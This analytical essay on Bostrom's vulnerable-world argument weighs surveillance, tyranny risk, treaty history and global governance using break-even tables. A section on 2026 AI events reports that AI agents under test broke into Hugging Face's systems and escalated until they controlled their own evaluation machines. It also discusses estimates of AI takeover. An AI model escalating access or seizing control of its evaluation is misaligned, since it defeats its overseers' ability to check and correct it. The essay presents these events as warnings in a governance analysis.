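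Ćirković accepts that the world could be unlucky enough to need "something similar" to the Panopticon, and he thinks some critics, including Hobson and Corry, misunderstand Bostrom on this point. As he reads the paper, the measures Bostrom suggests become more dangerous only in proportion to the threat they address. Bostrom leaves the overall balance open, but the summary for policymakers on his first page says that a general defence would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and doesn't mention tyranny. A government that wanted to justify such surveillance could easily quote the summary and ignore the rest of the paper.

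### Calm and panic

Bostrom responds to the danger of tyranny by arguing that a careful system built in calm conditions might forestall a worse one built in a panic. Without the careful system, the risk of tyranny from a hasty one is the chance that a crisis frightens governments into building it, multiplied by the chance that it then ends in tyranny. The careful system lowers the overall risk only if its own chance of ending in tyranny is smaller than that. If there is a 20 per cent chance of such a crisis, and half of all hasty systems would end in tyranny, the careful system's risk must be below 10 per cent. If the chance of a crisis is only 2 per cent, it must be below 1 per cent.

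The origin of the phone programme gives his argument some support. The government began collecting the records soon after the attacks of 11 September on the president's authority alone, and brought the programme before the special court only in 2006. This fits the idea that governments in a crisis act first and look for a legal basis later.

But a system that already exists would not necessarily prevent a panic. After a terrible attack, frightened leaders might remove the protections from the carefully designed system, which would be much quicker than building a new one. Bostrom's reply works only if the protections are hard to remove in an emergency, as they might be if they depended on cryptographic keys held by institutions that the leaders did not control.

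### A break-even test

Suppose that lasting tyranny and the devastation of civilisation are equally bad, and ignore the system's other costs and benefits. Let *q* be the probability of a danger that nothing else would stop, *e* the chance that the system would stop it, and *t* the amount the system adds to the probability of lasting tyranny. The system is worthwhile only if *q* × *e* is greater than *t*.

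The earlier calculations can supply rough values for *e*. A system that stops 90 per cent of attackers has about a 20 per cent chance of preventing devastation, one that stops 99.9 per cent has about a 58 per cent chance, and one that stops 99.999 per cent has about a 98 per cent chance. Since estimates of *q* for this century could reasonably range from 1 to 20 per cent, the table gives the largest added risk of tyranny that each system could justify:

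| Probability of a danger that nothing else would stop (*q*) | System stops 90 per cent of attackers | System stops 99.9 per cent | System stops 99.999 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4 per cent | 12 per cent | 20 per cent |

Someone who puts *q* at 5 per cent and expects the system to stop 99.9 per cent of attackers should therefore support the system only if it would add less than about three percentage points to the risk of tyranny. That is a demanding condition for a device that records everyone on Earth. Bostrom's argument about panic could make the condition easier to meet, because *t* is the net change in the risk of tyranny and might even be negative. The condition would be harder to meet if some states refused to take part, because *e* would fall sharply.

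These figures also overstate the case for surveillance, because the estimates of *q* include wars between states and hidden accidents, which watching individuals would do little to prevent. For this test, *q* should count only dangers from individuals and small groups.

But tyranny and devastation may not be equally bad. An event that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would be an unprecedented horror, but civilisation could probably recover from it. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might meet his separate definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent ruin of humanity's future potential. Someone who thinks such a tyranny would be five times as bad as devastation should divide every figure in the table by five. If the danger is extinction, the figures should be raised instead, since some people would prefer almost any government to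 extinction.

Much more limited policing, such as vetting the staff of dangerous laboratories or watching the links between violent extremists and skilled biologists, adds almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, so even a small benefit justifies it. But it doesn't help when the ingredients are in every house and the attacker has no record.

The answer could also change quickly. If somebody published an easy way to destroy a city and three were destroyed within a week, *q* would be close to 100 per cent. Someone who had reasonably opposed universal surveillance a month earlier could then have good reason to support it, provided that enough of civilisation survived the years it would take to build the system.

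## Can global governance be built in time, and do narrow agreements help?

Domestic policing can't stop a state that is itself the danger, and global surveillance fails if a few countries refuse to take part. Bostrom proposes strong global governance to solve both problems, but the world has never had it. The best evidence about how long it might take to build comes from agreements on single technologies, which required much less of the states that joined them.

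### How long earlier agreements took

| Agreement | Warning | Agreed | In force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | 1945, Hiroshima | Never | Never | An international authority would have owned the dangerous plants and inspected the rest |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945, Hiroshima | 1968 | 1970 | Inspectors check nuclear material that states declare |
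| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925, when a treaty banned the use of germs in war | 1972 | 1975 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915, the first large gas attack | 1993 | 1997 | Inspectors visit declared sites and can visit others at short notice |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1974, when chemists linked CFC gases to ozone loss | 1987 | 1989 | Governments report their own figures, and members restrict trade with outsiders |

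The four successful agreements took 25, 50, 82 and 15 years from warning to entry into force, though each starting date is a judgement. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took only 12 years counting from 1958, when Ireland proposed at the United Nations that states should stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

The table also leaves out treaties that have not yet entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several of the states that must ratify it haven't done so. Including such treaties would make the typical delay longer.

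Each of the five agreements covers a single kind of technology, and none would have given the world a general ability to deal with whatever danger came next. Systemic reform would therefore probably take even longer, unless a disaster made governments act faster.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The most ambitious proposal in the table came within a year of the warning. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy from the uranium mine onwards. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

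The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The American plan would have required it to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. But under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949.

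Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this period in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. They also think that secrecy may have done harm and that policymakers mostly muddled through.

This history offers mixed support for systemic reform. A great power offered, almost at once, to give up exclusive control of its most powerful weapon. But neither side trusted the other, and longer talks would not have changed that, so slow diplomacy doesn't explain the failure.

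### What separated success from failure

States signed the successful agreements when the leading powers had little to lose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being while the others promised not to acquire any. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention banning them. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes.

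Verification seems to have mattered more for keeping agreements than for reaching them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, which made it easier to sign. The Soviet Union then built up a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so even good inspections don't guarantee compliance.

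States also find it easier to cooperate when they know roughly where the danger lies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments in which players must each contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. If they don't know how much is enough, each player doubts that the others will pay, and contributions collapse even among players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Scientists could measure whether the ozone layer was thinning, but nobody has an equally clear way to measure the danger from most potential black balls.

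Experts can reduce that uncertainty. In *The case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI policy*, Stix and Maas contrast the Baruch Plan with the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists came to agree that such defences would destabilise nuclear deterrence. They kept to a few concrete goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and slowly persuaded both governments. Stix and Maas infer that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

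### A world authority that nobody could leave

None of these agreements could force a great power to give up something it really wanted to keep, but a world authority could. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argues that the usual idea of national security is badly suited to threats against humanity and may make them worse. If two rival governments each build a dangerous weapon because the other might, both are doing what national security seems to require. Sears would put the survival of humanity at the centre of security policy instead. Supporters of a world authority can add that somebody needs the power to act on that priority when governments don't share it.

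The main argument against a world authority is that a tyrant or faction might capture it, leaving nobody outside it to help. People have often escaped tyrannies by crossing a border, and foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Europe. Separate states also let people compare systems of government and copy the better ones. Kant, who wanted a federation of free states, warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

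Having many independent states protects people from worldwide tyranny, but it also makes dangerous technologies hard to stop. Suppose the world consisted of ten independent blocs, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant in a given century. The chance that all ten fell in the same century would be one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for a single world government. But if each bloc also had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to control a black ball, the chance that at least one failed would be 65 per cent, compared with perhaps 10 per cent for a world government. These figures exaggerate both differences, because a tyrant might conquer other blocs and blocs copy one another's mistakes.

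An authority with narrow powers, such as inspecting laboratories, would be less dangerous, but without an army it could not disarm a nuclear power that refused to cooperate. An authority strong enough to disarm the United States or China could do almost anything else it liked, whatever limits its charter set.

Governing some technologies may not require a world authority, because a few states control the resources those technologies depend on. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI and China holds 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would cover about 90 per cent of it. Because other governments would have little say, the article also proposes that "middle powers" pool their resources.

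### What the warnings of 2026 produced

Disasters have produced general institutions before. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. But even after two wars that had killed tens of millions of people, the five permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto, so the UN can't bind them on the matters that Bostrom's global governance would have to cover.

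The AI events of 2026 show how governments respond to a milder warning. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Patel (2026) interviewed one of the independent investigators in *Ajeya Cotra*, under the headline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Commentators in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed why the breach had caught public attention when years of talk about extinction had not. Jasmine Sun, one of the commentators, pointed out that many people were already angry about data centres and distrusted AI companies, and that this anger merged with the new fear of AI agents. The breach may therefore be only partly responsible for what followed.

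In September Dario Amodei called on companies and governments to slow the development of the most capable models. According to The Korea Times, his plan includes independent evaluators inside AI companies, thresholds for dangerous abilities and a path to shared standards. The article itself proposes moving from voluntary pledges to binding rules and then to an international enforcement body. Slowing AI is a targeted measure, but a body that could enforce the slowdown against both superpowers would be close to systemic reform.

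Companies have trouble slowing down by themselves. OpenAI did halt its largest training run for a few weeks when it found that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that every week of delay gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Each company would rather another went first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer.

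On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force. This makes it a weak targeted safeguard unless the auditors find problems that a company would rather hide and the company acts on them.

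Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on the same subject, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By then the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he describes a direct channel for warning the other side about serious AI incidents and expects the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

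Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

A channel for warnings and an unwritten promise about military decisions are targeted measures, and neither gives anyone power over a state that breaks its word. They also build on work that began before the breach. Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, notes that the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

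An incident channel would work better if both sides had agreed in advance what counts as an incident. Mengesha notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear accidents, and that international health rules oblige states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and governments would state how they would respond to a given emergency, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to do so. Such a registry could speed up the response to a crisis, even if its members disagreed about how likely one was.

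The elections of November 2026 changed the prospects for American law more than the accord did. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if the rules slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

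Wiblin expects narrow measures to have the best chance, such as making companies protect their models from theft and restoring export controls on chips. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists a much more drastic bill in Congress, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar and dated 23 September, that would ban artificial superintelligence. The ban would still be a targeted measure, and it would bind only the United States.

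By the end of November, the warnings had produced voluntary promises, a channel for talking and more support for narrow laws, but no systemic reform. That is weak evidence that reform will never come, because less than five months had passed since the breach and even the Montreal Protocol took 15 years. The first responses to the 1974 ozone warning were also narrow and national, such as the American ban on CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978.

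A more harmful incident might have a larger effect. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms control negotiators, expect an "AI Chernobyl". In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they imagine 93 million people losing power for a month and two million dying. They expect that Trump and Xi would then negotiate a halt directly, because a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. But they say the technology to verify such a halt doesn't exist yet. If they are right, a disaster could persuade both countries to agree to a halt, but neither could check that the other was complying.

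It would be reckless to rely on a disaster to change policy. The disaster would have to be severe enough to prompt change without itself being the catastrophe, and nobody can choose how severe it will be. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, the first attack might leave few people alive to learn from it.

### What Christiano thinks is still missing

Christiano, a researcher who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks there is far too little time for diplomacy at its usual pace. In three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take control from humans within three years. He spoke for himself and stressed that any number was a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the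 chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

If the risk stayed at 15 per cent for every three years, the cumulative risk would reach 56 per cent over the 15 years the Montreal Protocol needed. Christiano doesn't claim the risk would stay constant, and many people think his estimates are too high. But even a three-year risk of only 3 per cent would give a cumulative risk of 14 per cent over the same period.

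He compares the Hugging Face breach with an attempted takeover. The agents escalated step by step until they controlled the computers running their own evaluation. In his view, though, they had no ambition to take over completely and did not see humans as obstacles. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, so that they and governments can build the security, risk management and institutions needed to stop later, when stopping would matter most.

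Security comes early in this plan because a pause is useless if somebody steals the model. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a very powerful system halfway through its development, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. In the same interview, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice such a problem in time.

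According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), the final lecture covered scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation. These measures are targeted, but together they need institutions that could make companies in rival countries stop at the same time. Such institutions would be a real but limited addition to global governance.

One way to enforce a halt is to control advanced chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide register of these chips, licences for their buyers and hardware that blocks training beyond a permitted amount. They model the proposal on the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons. They admit that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will may be missing.

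In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected in November that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated while training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which governments can find without watching anyone's home. But it could become more accurate as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a developer could reach today's limit of ability with about a thousandth of the power, and inspectors would have to look at much smaller machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the computing threshold, which would keep the rule effective but widen the surveillance.

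### Whether narrow agreements grow

Supporters of targeted measures hope that a modest agreement can become a strong one. Nuclear inspections did become stronger. Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a site that inspectors had visited regularly.

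In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, a model for stronger inspection agreements. States that accept it report far more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared places and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. About 140 states have brought one into force. Strengthening the inspections took six years, compared with 25 to bring the original treaty into force.

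But states can still refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The inspectors' powers have also stayed within one field. Inspectors are much better at finding secret uranium plants than they were in 1990, but they have no authority over biology laboratories. Bostrom's argument requires governance to extend to new fields as well as grow stronger within one.

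The Montreal Protocol became both stricter and broader. The original text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, members agreed to phase them out completely and created a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992, they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In 2016, they extended the treaty to HFCs, gases that barely harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. A treaty to protect the ozone layer thus came to address climate change too, though companies had adopted HFCs largely because the treaty had banned the chemicals they replaced, and much the same industry made both.

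This growth owed a lot to the treaty's design. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratification. Panels of scientists regularly report on whether the limits are strict enough. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither feature. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, and the United States rejected the result in 2001.

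The European Union is the nearest example of a narrow agreement turning into general government. In 1951 six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and over the next four decades this grew into a union with its own court and parliament. Some of the members had been at war with one another until 1945, so past hostility doesn't have to prevent such growth. But they were neighbours who relied on American protection, while the United States and China have no common protector to bring them together. Even now, each EU member decides whether to send its own army to war.

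Advocates of a treaty can still learn from these cases that an incident channel between the United States and China is more likely to grow if its founding documents let the two sides easily add new kinds of incident, perhaps including biological ones. Bishop's proposal already puts AI-assisted biological attacks and mirror life on the agenda.

Other policies can undermine such growth. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but they agree that if the world is going to need a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

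### Whether narrow measures crowd out reform

A modest measure might instead make people feel that somebody has dealt with the problem. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, using a green default that gives households renewable electricity unless they choose otherwise. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering the default reduced support for a carbon tax. The researchers think the default gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

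When they disclosed how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared, and people supported the default as much as before. A government that introduces DNA screening could similarly tell the public which attacks the screening would not stop.

The experiments measured opinions about a domestic tax, not negotiations between states, so we don't know how large the effect would be for global governance. A voter who learns about a new default may forget about the carbon tax, but diplomats have professional reasons to remember what a treaty leaves out. The closest parallel in 2026 is the White House accord, which could make a binding law seem unnecessary. Public support for rules was still very high after the elections, but we can't tell from opinion polls whether it would have been higher without the accord.

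### How much delay would cancel the gain

A simple model shows how much crowding out it would take for targeted safeguards to do net harm. Suppose the risk of devastation is 1 per cent a year, and systemic reform takes 30 years to build and then ends the risk. The chance of devastation before reform arrives is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. Safeguards that halve the yearly risk reduce this to 14 per cent. Safeguards that also delay reform do net harm only if the delay is longer than 30 years, because 60 years at half the risk is about as dangerous as 30 years at the full risk.

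In general, if reform would take T years and safeguards remove a fraction *f* of the yearly risk, the delay that cancels their benefit is approximately T × *f*/(1 − *f*):

| Share of the yearly risk that safeguards remove | Chance of devastation if reform still takes 30 years | Delay that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 24 per cent | 3 years |
| 25 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 years |
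| 50 per cent | 14 per cent | 30 years |
| 90 per cent | 3 per cent | 270 years |

Strong safeguards are therefore worth having even if they delay reform by decades. But weak safeguards are a concern when they reassure people much more than they protect them. For example, a voluntary promise that removed a tenth of the risk but postponed a binding agreement by five years would leave the world in more danger.

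The 30 years is within the range of the treaty record, but the yearly risk is a guess, and the model leaves out several things. The risk may rise as technology improves. If the risk without safeguards were 1 per cent a year for the first 30 years and 3 per cent afterwards, safeguards that halved it throughout would reduce the total risk only if they delayed reform by less than about ten years. Safeguards may also lose their effect, as filters on AI models do once a comparable model is free to download. If they halved a constant 1 per cent risk for only ten years, a five-year delay to reform would cancel the gain.

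The model also omits some considerations that favour safeguards. Reform would probably leave some danger in place and might add a risk of tyranny, so delaying it would do less harm than the model implies. Safeguards could also bring reform closer, much as inspectors' discoveries in Iraq led to stronger inspections.

The model also assumes that reform will eventually come. If instead it has only an even chance of arriving after 30 years, and otherwise never arrives, relying on it without safeguards gives a 45 per cent risk of devastation over a century. Safeguards that halve the yearly risk give 39 per cent, even if they end any chance of reform. Over two centuries, relying on reform is less risky, at 56 per cent compared with 63 per cent for safeguards alone.
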